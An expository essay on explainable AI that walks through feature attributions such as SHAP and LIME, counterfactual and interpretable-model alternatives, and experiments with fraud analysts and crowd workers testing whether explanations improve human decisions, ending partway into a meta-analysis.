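# Is Explainability a False Promise? The Evidence on Whether Explanations of AI Help the People Who Use Them

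## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and what is it supposed to do?

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), a branch of computer science, try to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. An explanation is the information that designers show with the output for that purpose, such as a list of the factors that most influenced it or a sentence about what would have led to a different result. Designers offer explanations to doctors considering a computer's diagnosis, to engineers looking for a fault, and to people whom a bank or public agency has turned down. Whether explanations help any of these people has to be tested by experiment, and the results have not always matched what the designers expected.

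Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a model. The model is a mathematical function that takes the fields of the application form (income, existing debts, length of credit history and so on) and predicts the probability that the applicant will default. Engineers set the function's internal numbers with a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs fit what happened to past loans. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off.

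People call such a model a black box when they cannot see how it gets from inputs to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) applies the term to functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. Large neural networks are black boxes even to their makers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe the internal states of such networks as millions of interdependent variables. An engineer at the bank could print out every variable and still be unable to tell the applicant why she scored 0.9.

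### A score for each input

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method for doing this. In rough outline, LIME would explain the applicant's refusal by making many altered copies of her application, each with some fields blanked out, and running them through the bank's model. It would then fit a simple weighted sum of a few fields to the results, giving the copies closest to the original more influence on the fit. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum approximates the model only for applications similar to hers, so an applicant with very different finances would need a new one.

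For images, the scores usually take the form of a saliency map, a picture with the influential regions highlighted. A bank whose model valued houses from photographs could show its surveyor which parts of a photograph influenced the valuation. Rudin objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

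*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which rests on firmer mathematics. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the model's average output and its output for this person.

Suppose the bank's model has two inputs, the applicant's debts and her short credit history. If we know neither, our best guess at the output is the average over all applicants, 0.2. The expected output is 0.5 if we know only her debts, 0.3 if we know only her credit history, and 0.9 if we know both. The explanation has to account for the 0.7 difference between 0.2 and 0.9. How much each input adds depends on which we learn first, so the Shapley rule averages each input's contribution over every order.

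| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average | **0.45** | **0.25** | **0.7** |

The general formula for the score of input *i*, in a model with *M* inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs and *f(S)* is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs it is always one half, which gives the averages in the table.

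Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of assigning additive scores that meets all three of these conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Summing over every set of inputs is impractical when a model has many, since twenty inputs already make over a million sets. Software therefore approximates the sum, often by assuming that the inputs are independent, which income and debts are not.

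The scores 0.45 and 0.25 correctly divide the 0.7 between debts and credit history, but they don't show whether the prediction is right. They would be the same for an applicant who went on to repay in full. They also don't show what would change the prediction. Debts alone account for 0.3 of the 0.7 and credit history alone for 0.1. The other 0.3 arises only when the two occur together, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. A second model with no such interaction, whose expected output is 0.65 when only the debts are known and 0.45 when only the credit history is known, would produce the same scores. But if the bank's cut-off is 0.6 and the credit history is removed from the application, the first model accepts the applicant at 0.5 and the second refuses her at 0.65. She also couldn't work out from the scores how far her debts would have to fall for the bank to accept her.

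*Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) also warns that different methods can explain the same prediction differently, and that their scores often reflect correlations in the training data. A high score for debts therefore doesn't prove that debts cause defaults.

### Counterfactuals, past cases, readable models and written reasons

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have made the loan if the income had been £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would change the decision. It can do this by trying inputs and observing the outputs, without access to the model's internals. Usually several different changes would work, and the smallest may involve something the applicant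 cannot alter, such as age. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that offering several diverse counterfactuals will often help more than offering only the nearest one. They also point out that a counterfactual describes only how the output depends on the inputs. It can be true of the model without identifying anything that causes borrowers to default.

Another approach shows past cases that resemble the present one. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), an IBM paper on a software toolkit for explanations, gives the example of a loan officer who checks a model's approval of an applicant by looking at similar people the bank also approved. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes the toolkit's public demonstration, in which the officer sees similar customers and whether they repaid. Unlike an attribution, which is only about the model, repayment records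 are information about borrowers, which the officer could use to judge the applicant without the model.

Attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases can all serve as post-hoc explanations, which a program computes after the fact for a model that was not built to be readable. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The bank might use a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds points for each late payment. Rudin argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use such models and stop trying to explain black boxes. Her central argument concerns faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so the bank would not need the original. Any other explanation is wrong some of the time, and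 the person reading it cannot tell when. An explanation can even match a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produced them. For example, age and criminal history correlate with race in American data, so a rule based on race could mimic a re-arrest model that never uses race.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation generally cannot be completely faithful to the model, so they aim for faithfulness near the case being explained. They tested their method, LIME, on models whose important inputs they already knew, and it identified more than 90 per cent of those inputs. Whether the remaining error is acceptable depends on what the explanation is used for.

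The disagreement is also about whether readable models are less accurate. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. Rudin calls this a myth when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised fields. A model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Loan applications are data of this sort, so her argument is strong for the bank. It is much weaker for a system that reads letters or holds a conversation, for which there is no three-rule alternative.

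Such systems introduce the newest form of explanation, the rationale, which is a written justification that a language model gives for its own answer. A bank could give a language model the whole application file and ask for a recommendation with reasons. The reasons would be fluent and specific to the case, and the officer could ask follow-up questions. But the model produces them the same way it produces any other text. Sarkar (2024) argues that such statements have no grounding in the mechanism that produced the answer, and so are not explanations in the sense usual in XAI research. Asking for reasons may well improve the answer, as Sarkar allows, but that does not make the reasons a report of how the model reached it. People still rely on them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, start with users who have no guarantee that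 an answer is correct and must use the model's reasoning traces and explanations to decide whether to trust it.

### Where the demand came from, and what people want explanations for

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) describes early AI programs that drew logical inferences from symbols people could more or less read, and that could print their chain of inferences as an explanation. By its account, machine learning replaced these programs because it worked better, and this kind of explanation was lost. The document was a call for proposals that opened a four-year research programme and gave the field its present name and much of its momentum. The programme sought methods that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One of its imagined users was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations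 to pursue.

The programme's manager showed prospective bidders a set of slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). The slides list questions such a user might ask a machine, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" They also list ways to measure success, including user satisfaction and whether the explanation improves the user's decisions and task performance. Later critics who judged explanations by whether they improve decisions were using a standard that had been part of the promise from the beginning.

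In the same year, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers dispute whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Selbst and Powles (2017) argue in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that it does, while Wachter and colleagues argue that the regulation contains no such binding right. Companies and researchers responded to the regulation despite this dispute. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a change of course, names the DARPA programme and the GDPR as the two events that established explainable AI as a field. Demand for explanations has since spread well beyond the military and data protection. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires*, regulators,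 boards and customers now expect explanations, and many organisations treat the tools that produce them as evidence that their AI behaves responsibly.

This general demand covers several purposes that have little in common. One is to help a decision-maker judge a model's advice. The loan officer sees a predicted risk of 0.9 and must decide whether to follow or override it, and an explanation might expose a bad reason behind a bad prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly argue that if a doctor can see that the model based its flu diagnosis on the patient's sneezing and headache, the doctor can use medical knowledge to decide whether to accept it.

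Developers and auditors want explanations to help them find faults in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data would score well in testing and fail in use, and a list of influential inputs with the identification number at the top would reveal the problem. A bank executive or a regulator similarly cares about how the model behaves across all applicants, and little about Alice's case. In practice, explanations have mostly been used to examine models in these ways. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studied how organisations deploy explanations, found that they served engineers and developers better than end users.

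The people affected by a decision want something different. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims for them: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* summarises a case before the EU's Court of Justice that began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment.

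An explanation that suits one of these people may be useless to another. A chart of the model's behaviour across 50,000 customers is no use to the refused applicant, and advice on raising her income will not help her contest the refusal if the bank has recorded someone else's debts against her name. Arya and colleagues therefore match similar cases to the loan officer, something close to a counterfactual to the applicant, and a simplified copy of the whole model to the executive. These pairings are sensible, but they are based on reasoning about what each person would want to know, not on evidence of what each person does with the explanation. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes with approval the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who calls explainability a contradictory notion because its advocates have never settled whether it is for the people who build the models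 or the people who use them.

### The charge of a false promise

Critics who call explainability a false promise claim that organisations adopt explanations for benefits that nobody has shown they deliver. These critics can still accept that explanations sometimes help. Their objection also differs from Rudin's complaint about faithfulness, because an explanation could describe the bank's model perfectly without changing the loan officer's decisions. Answering the objection would require showing that people do better with a prediction and its explanation than with the same prediction alone.

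Such demonstrations are rare for a field of this size. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers containing keywords on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 included terms that suggested people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, 0.7 per cent of the total, reported a human study of some form. The figure probably overstates the neglect somewhat, because a keyword search includes papers that claim no benefit to users and can miss experiments described in unexpected words. Even if the true share were several times higher, the vast majority of the papers would still present methods that no one had tested on people. One reason, according to *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), is that researchers typically optimise their methods for narrow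 technical objectives with little connection to the uses they claim for them.

A lack of evidence that explanations help does not show that they fail, and there are now enough experiments to examine the results instead of just counting papers. Those results conflict. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, notes that people often assume explanations are beneficial, while some studies find improvement and others find no effect or harm. Part of the difficulty is that a result for one purpose is little guide to the others. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* proposes requiring anyone who introduces a new method to name the task it improves and describe how a person would use the explanation to do that task better.

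The original LIME paper shows how easily the purposes of explanation can be confused. Ribeiro and colleagues write that a doctor is clearly better placed to decide with an intelligible explanation. In their experiments with people, which went well, crowd workers picked the better of two text classifiers and deleted misleading words from a model's vocabulary, and graduate students worked out what was wrong with an image classifier. These tasks all involve finding faults in a model. But the doctor has to decide whether to trust a single prediction, and the paper tested that decision with simulated users, programs assumed to be able to recognise an untrustworthy input.

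## How can one tell whether an explanation has helped?

The simulated users in the LIME paper stood in for a doctor. Researchers often use such substitutes because testing an explanation on its intended users is slow and expensive. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted tests of explanations into three levels, by whether real people take part and whether they do the real task.

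### Three levels and four requirements

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher chooses a property that software can measure, such as an explanation's faithfulness or length, and treats it as a sign of quality. At the bank, this might mean checking that altering the fields with the highest scores changes the predicted risk the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such tests for methods that are still immature, for kinds of explanation that earlier experiments with people have validated, and for cases where experimenting on people would be unethical. The weakness of these tests is that the chosen property may not make explanations more helpful. For example, a method for shortening explanations could score well even if nobody has shown that short explanations help loan officers.

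Human-grounded evaluation gives real people a simplified task. They are usually lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than specialists. In forward simulation, the experimenter shows a volunteer a loan application and an explanation, and asks what the model will predict. In counterfactual simulation, the volunteer says what would have to change for the model to predict something else. Both are proxies for the loan officer's real task, which is to judge whether the applicant will repay, whatever the model predicts. How well people guess the model's output has turned out to be a poor guide to how well they do the real task.

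In application-grounded evaluation, researchers have real users do the real task and measure success by the standards of that setting. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients with and without it, and the researchers count the correct diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shortened version of the task, as long as specialists do it. They recommend comparing the result with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped, which is a demanding benchmark.

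Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, set four requirements for a test of whether an explanation is useful in practice:

1. a real task, with a measure of success that reflects what the organisation is trying to achieve;
2. real data from the setting, with all its complications;
3. real users, who have the relevant expertise and do this work anyway;
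4. a design that isolates what the explanation adds, with enough cases to detect a difference.

For the bank, that means loan officers deciding on real applications, with results measured in money lost to defaults and good customers turned away. Most of the list comes from *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), an earlier paper by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and two colleagues, which also explains why volunteers from the internet cannot stand in for specialists. The result depends on how the prediction and the explanation combine with the user's own knowledge, which volunteers lack. A loan officer might see that a high score for "short credit history" means little for a recent immigrant, something a volunteer might miss.

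### What to compare the explanation with

Suppose the bank gives its officers a predicted risk and an explanation for every application, and losses from defaults fall by a fifth. The predictions alone may have caused the drop. To find out, the bank needs an AI-only condition, a comparison group of officers who see the same predictions without the explanations. The difference in losses between the two groups is the added value of the explanations.

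Even in careful medical work, researchers have left out the group that sees only the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 trial in which five anaesthesiologists used recordings of past operations to judge whether a patient was at risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood. The doctors did better with a system that showed both a prediction and a SHAP explanation than with their own knowledge alone. This is good evidence for the system but no evidence for the explanations, because no one in the trial saw the prediction without one.

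Comparison with an AI-only group shows whether adding an explanation changed the results, but not why. The officers may have learned something from the explanation. They may also have slowed down because there was more to read, or felt reassured that the computer's advice had reasons behind it. To separate these possibilities, researchers can use a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful. Any effect it has must come from its mere presence.

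*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises the classic psychology experiments by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in which uninformative explanations influenced people until the experimenters raised the stakes of the decision. Informative explanations still influenced people when the stakes were higher. The uninformative ones probably worked at low stakes because people paid little attention to their content.

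Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations of chess moves. Online workers practised on simple puzzles while a program recommended moves, then solved new puzzles by themselves. One group got no explanations. Another got placebos, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. A third got explanations they could use, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a follow-up, reports that players with usable explanations did significantly better in the test than players with placebos. So the content of an explanation can matter. But the researchers wrote these explanations themselves, to teach chess. A list of feature scores that software computes from a model may teach the reader nothing about the task.

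Shymanski and colleagues expect almost any explanation to satisfy users more than none, so they consider a comparison with no explanation too weak when the measure is satisfaction. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found something similar for confidence, using language models as stand-ins for human readers. They gave the language models forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without fluent written explanations. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but confidence rose, and a placebo test traced the rise to the presence of text, whatever it said. These results are a reason to run the test on people, but they can't replace it.

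A placebo group can't replace the AI-only group. If real explanations and placebos both slow officers down by ten seconds, comparing the two will show no difference, and the bank will miss that both have made things worse.

### Why accuracy alone can mislead

Even with the right comparison groups, a researcher has to choose what to measure, and the obvious choice is the share of correct decisions. Suppose an AI gives people 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. Each decision has only two options, so anyone who overrides wrong advice gets the right answer.

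| | AI-only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | 10 | 5 |
| **Correct decisions (of 100)** | **70** | **73** |
| Underreliance: right advice rejected | 25% | 15% |
| Overreliance: wrong advice followed | 50% | 75% |

Accuracy rises by three points, which would look like a success if it were the only figure reported. But people now catch only 5 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 10. If they were there to catch errors, the explanations have made them half as useful at that job.

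The gain doesn't show that people became better at telling good advice from bad. They overrode the AI 30 times without explanations and 17 times with them. Of the 30 overrides, 20 were mistakes, so if people had picked 13 of the 30 at random and followed the advice instead, they could have expected to gain about 8.7 correct decisions and lose about 4.3. That is a net gain of about 4.3, compared with 3 from the explanations. Telling people to trust the AI a bit more would have worked at least as well as explaining its advice, and they would have scored 80 if they had always followed it.

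The explanations removed 8 needless overrides but added 5 cases of following bad advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following bad advice is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a needless override, the group with the higher accuracy did worse overall.

Whether explanations appear to help also depends on how often the AI is wrong in the experiment, which the researcher may have chosen. If people follow right advice and override wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, but only half the advice is right, accuracy is 62.5 per cent without explanations and 55 per cent with them. Explanations now appear to do harm, although people's behaviour hasn't changed. An experimenter who adds AI errors to make the task more interesting can reverse the result without noticing.

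For these reasons, researchers increasingly report overreliance and underreliance separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Thirteen of the experiments reported overreliance, eight reported underreliance, and sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Even these counts can be misleading, because a loan officer who agrees with the computer might have reached the same conclusion unaided. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people therefore gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. This lets researchers count how often people abandoned a wrong answer for right advice and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. However, loan officers do not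 normally record a decision before seeing the computer's advice, and having to do so may change how they use it.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two experiments on online payment fraud show how much these choices matter. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, which was run with Feedzai, whose software screens orders for an online retailer. The software scores each order for risk and decides the clear cases. Human analysts review the orders the model is least certain about.

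Three professional analysts, all experienced with the system, reviewed 200 past orders between them using only each order's details and history, and 200 more with the model's score as well. They then reviewed 900 with both the score and an explanation, 300 for each of three feature-attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is for models built from decision trees. Every explanation listed the six most influential inputs, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

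The analysts were right 62 per cent of the time with the order details alone. Adding the score reduced this to 51 per cent, hardly better than guessing, because the researchers had chosen the orders so that half were fraudulent. Accuracy rose to between 57 and 60 per cent with explanations. The average decision took 60 seconds with the details alone, 45 with the score, and 43 to 50 with the explanations.

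The explanations seem to have recovered half or more of the accuracy that analysts lost in the AI-only condition, where they saw the score without explanations. Analysts given both the score and the explanations still made faster but worse decisions than analysts working without any AI. Without the AI-only condition, the trial would have made the explanations look responsible for a loss of accuracy that the score caused.

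Jesus and colleagues say in their summary that all three methods improved accuracy over the score alone, but the improvement was not statistically significant in their own tests. (Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant, which the original paper does not support.) Jesus and colleagues had chosen the number of orders to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, but the gains were between 5 and 9, so the experiment was too small to settle whether they were real.

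Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, then repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' ordinary work. The same three analysts reviewed orders they had not seen before, of which 15 per cent were fraudulent, the true rate among those that the software sends for review. The analysts could approve an order, decline it or, as in their daily work, escalate it to a senior colleague. Each condition, including two placebo conditions, had 500 orders. The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure based on money.

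They call this measure Percent Dollar Regret. It is the revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what it would earn if every decision were right. With the values they chose, the formula is

Regret = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of genuine orders declined) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine orders)

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) explain the numbers in a longer version of the paper. A genuine order counts for four times its price, because the researchers estimate that a customer's later purchases are worth three times the first. Declining a genuine order costs 0.8 times its price (0.5 + 0.1 × 3), because they assume a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing the later purchases. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its price, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and pays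 a fee, and may also attract more fraud and penalties from the card companies.

If three of 20 $100 orders are fraudulent, perfect decisions would be worth 17 × $400, or $6,800. An analyst who approves one of the frauds and gets everything else right loses $300, a regret of 4.4 per cent. One who catches every fraud but declines one genuine order loses $80, a regret of 1.2 per cent. Both made 19 correct decisions out of 20, so their accuracy is the same. Accuracy can also make careless decisions look good. An analyst who approved all 20 orders without looking at them would have an accuracy of 85 per cent, higher than the real analysts achieved in any condition of the experiment, but a regret of 13.2 per cent.

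| What the analysts saw | Regret (%) | Average time (s) | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Details and score (AI-only) | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| With SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
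| With random explanations | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

The score made the analysts 28 seconds faster. The researchers added ten minutes to the time of every escalated order to account for the senior colleague's work, and with this adjustment the drop in escalations explains about 22 of the 28 seconds. The score also raised accuracy by almost six points, but regret hardly changed because the analysts declined fewer genuine orders, a mistake that costs little, and caught no more frauds.

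None of the three explanation methods improved on the score alone. The differences in regret were small enough to be due to chance. The differences in time were clearer. Decisions took about 16 seconds longer with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. Since the retailer pays for the analysts' time, the explanations made the system slightly worse.

The LIME row is a real example of the problem with accuracy. Analysts with LIME had the highest accuracy of any group and also the highest regret, so a company choosing a method by accuracy would have picked the one that lost it the most money. These analysts declined fewer genuine orders but let more frauds through. With about 75 frauds in each condition, they caught roughly 29, compared with 37 in the AI-only condition. That gap of eight frauds could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that LIME did harm.

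The placebo explanations were designed to be uninformative. The random ones listed inputs drawn by chance from those the model uses. The irrelevant ones listed details such as the seconds on the order's time stamp or whether the price contained a 4, each coloured red or green at random. Regret with these placebos was 9.0 and 9.7 per cent, no worse than with the real explanations. The analysts' decisions therefore provide no evidence that the content of the real explanations helped them.

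The analysts were still more confident when they had explanations. They were sure of their decision 12 per cent of the time with the order details alone, 24 per cent with the score added, and 27, 33 and 36 per cent with SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME. They were therefore most confident with LIME, the method that had the highest regret. With the placebo explanations, their confidence fell back to about the level with the score alone. They also rated the information as worse than when they had neither score nor explanation, although all the order details were still on the screen. So they could tell a sensible explanation from a foolish one, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals that an experienced analyst already sees, so the explanations gave the analysts no new information to use.

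The experiment has serious limits. It included only three analysts, though they were all the company had for this work, so the researchers could randomly assign only the orders, not the people. They also ran the conditions in a fixed sequence, first showing the order details, then adding the score, then SHAP and the other explanations, and finally the placebos. Practice may therefore account for some of the differences. SHAP may have been slowest because it was the first explanation the analysts saw, and they may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos. The rise in confidence is harder to attribute to practice, since confidence fell again at the end.

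The analysts also got no feedback on their results during the experiment, although they would have at work, so they had no chance to learn when an explanation deserved attention. Regret is a noisy measure because it depends heavily on a few expensive mistakes. The researchers tried many other values for the costs in the formula and found no significant difference. An unlucky choice of weights therefore doesn't explain the result, but the experiment could still have missed a modest benefit.

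Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first experiment and attribute this to the more realistic design. They are probably right about the score, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Analysts who expect one order in seven to be fraudulent will do badly when the true share is a half. But so many things changed between the experiments that no one can say which mattered. The results on explanations differ less, since neither experiment found a statistically significant gain in correct decisions over the score alone. The first experiment left open the possibility of a benefit of several points, but the second, with more orders and a better measure, did not support it.

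### Matching papers to reviewers

Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the second fraud experiment, describe it together with a project on scientific peer review. At a large conference, a senior academic called a meta-reviewer assigns each submitted paper to reviewers with the right expertise. A model helps by scoring how closely each candidate's past work resembles the paper. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated what else would help the meta-reviewer choose.

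Chen and Talwalkar recount that the team started with a proxy task because it was hard to get time from the fraud analysts. The team recruited 271 people online and gave each of them 16 short summaries of news stories. Participants had three minutes per summary to decide which of three articles it came from. Everyone saw the model's similarity scores. One group, the AI-only condition, saw nothing more. A second also saw SHAP highlights on the words that had raised or lowered the score, and a third saw key sentences selected by a summarising program. Two more groups saw highlights that the researchers had designed for this task, which marked the sentences and phrases in each article that most resembled the summary.

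Twelve of the questions were hard because all three articles covered the same topic and differed only in details. Participants who saw only the scores answered 46.6 per cent of these correctly. Those with SHAP highlights answered 35.2 per cent correctly and those with key sentences 36.7 per cent, both significantly worse. The better of the two purpose-built methods raised accuracy to 58.6 per cent and cut the average time from 42 seconds to 33. Yet most participants in every group with highlights said the highlights had helped, even in the groups where the highlights had reduced accuracy.

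One of the summaries, about a volcano in Chile, mentioned that rivers had risen, a detail found only in the correct article. The purpose-built methods visibly highlighted that detail, but SHAP did not. SHAP was working as intended, because it is designed to show what influenced the model's score. On the hard questions, though, the article with the highest score was the right one only a third of the time, no better than guessing among three. An explanation of those scores could only direct readers to whatever had influenced them, and the scores were no help in choosing the right article.

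The purpose-built highlights provide information about the documents rather than explain the AI, much as repayment records give the loan officer information about borrowers. They would be just as useful if the model did not exist. Their success is evidence that it helps to assist people with the task, but it doesn't show that a better explanation of the model would have worked. SHAP may also have failed partly because of how its highlights were presented, since participants who saw them were the most likely to complain that there were too many.

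This study and the second fraud experiment have opposite strengths. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned many people to groups, so neither practice nor one analyst's habits can explain their results. But no meta-reviewers took part, and the participants did not assign reviewers to papers. Chen and Talwalkar conclude from the two projects that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one experiment with three specialists and one with news articles, although the two results agree.

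### Why realistic tests remain rare

In 2022 Amarasinghe and colleagues called their experiment the most robust of its kind to date. It had three participants, which suggests that earlier experiments of this kind were few or weak.

Realistic studies are hard to arrange. A researcher needs an organisation that will open its systems to outsiders, past cases whose right answers are now known, and specialists who can spare the time. The fraud analysts had to interrupt their normal work to take part. Research on human subjects usually needs formal approval as well. It is much easier to run a study with a public dataset and a few hundred online workers. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

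Cost is not the only reason researchers don't test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues found 109 papers whose summaries used the terms of human testing but which tested nothing on people. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others implied that an explanation in ordinary language must be easy to understand. When researchers did test on people, the participants were often students, or two or three specialists, and 13 papers did not say how many people took part. Many of the questions were also weak. Some researchers asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative.

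Chen and Talwalkar propose a preliminary test called simulated user evaluation. The researcher trains a second model on exactly what a person would see (the order, the score and the explanation) to predict whether the order was fraudulent. If this model does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains nothing that would help an analyst. When they tried this with Feedzai, the results agreed with those of the human experiment. The method can rule out uninformative explanations before they take up experts' time, but it can't show that people will make good use of the rest. Testing that still requires analysts.

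## What do the experiments show when they are pooled?

The second fraud experiment had only three analysts, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis to look for effects that single experiments are too small to detect, giving the most weight to the most precise results. The experiments are hard to combine partly because they use different scales. One might count correct loan decisions out of 20, and another might score essays out of seven.

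Meta-analysts get round this by converting each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary within a group. If loan officers with explanations judge 72 per cent of applications correctly, officers in the AI-only condition judge 70 per cent correctly, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the standardised difference is (72 − 70) ÷ 10 = 0.2. Researchers commonly call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

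Each experiment tests a different sample of people, so the results would vary by chance even if explanations had the same effect everywhere. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond what chance would produce. Its usual measure, I², estimates the percentage of the total variation that is heterogeneity. When I² is near zero, the experiments could all be measuring the same effect. When it is near 100 per cent, the effect differs between experiments, and the average may be a poor guide to any particular setting.

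### The average added value of an explanation

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, participants made choices that had a right answer, such as whether a hotel review was fake, a mushroom was edible or a borrower would repay, and the outcome was the share of correct choices. Haag included only studies in which each participant worked under one condition, which excludes the fraud experiments, where the same analysts worked under every condition. Haag also left out studies in which people guessed what the model would predict, and discarded 82 articles because they had no suitable comparison group.

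*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), by Alufaisan and four colleagues, is typical of the studies that remained. Participants predicted people's incomes from census data, or whether defendants would be arrested again. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. The predictions made people more accurate, but the rules produced no significant further gain.

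| What Haag compared | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **AI with explanations, against AI-only** | **0.09** | **0.01 to 0.16** |
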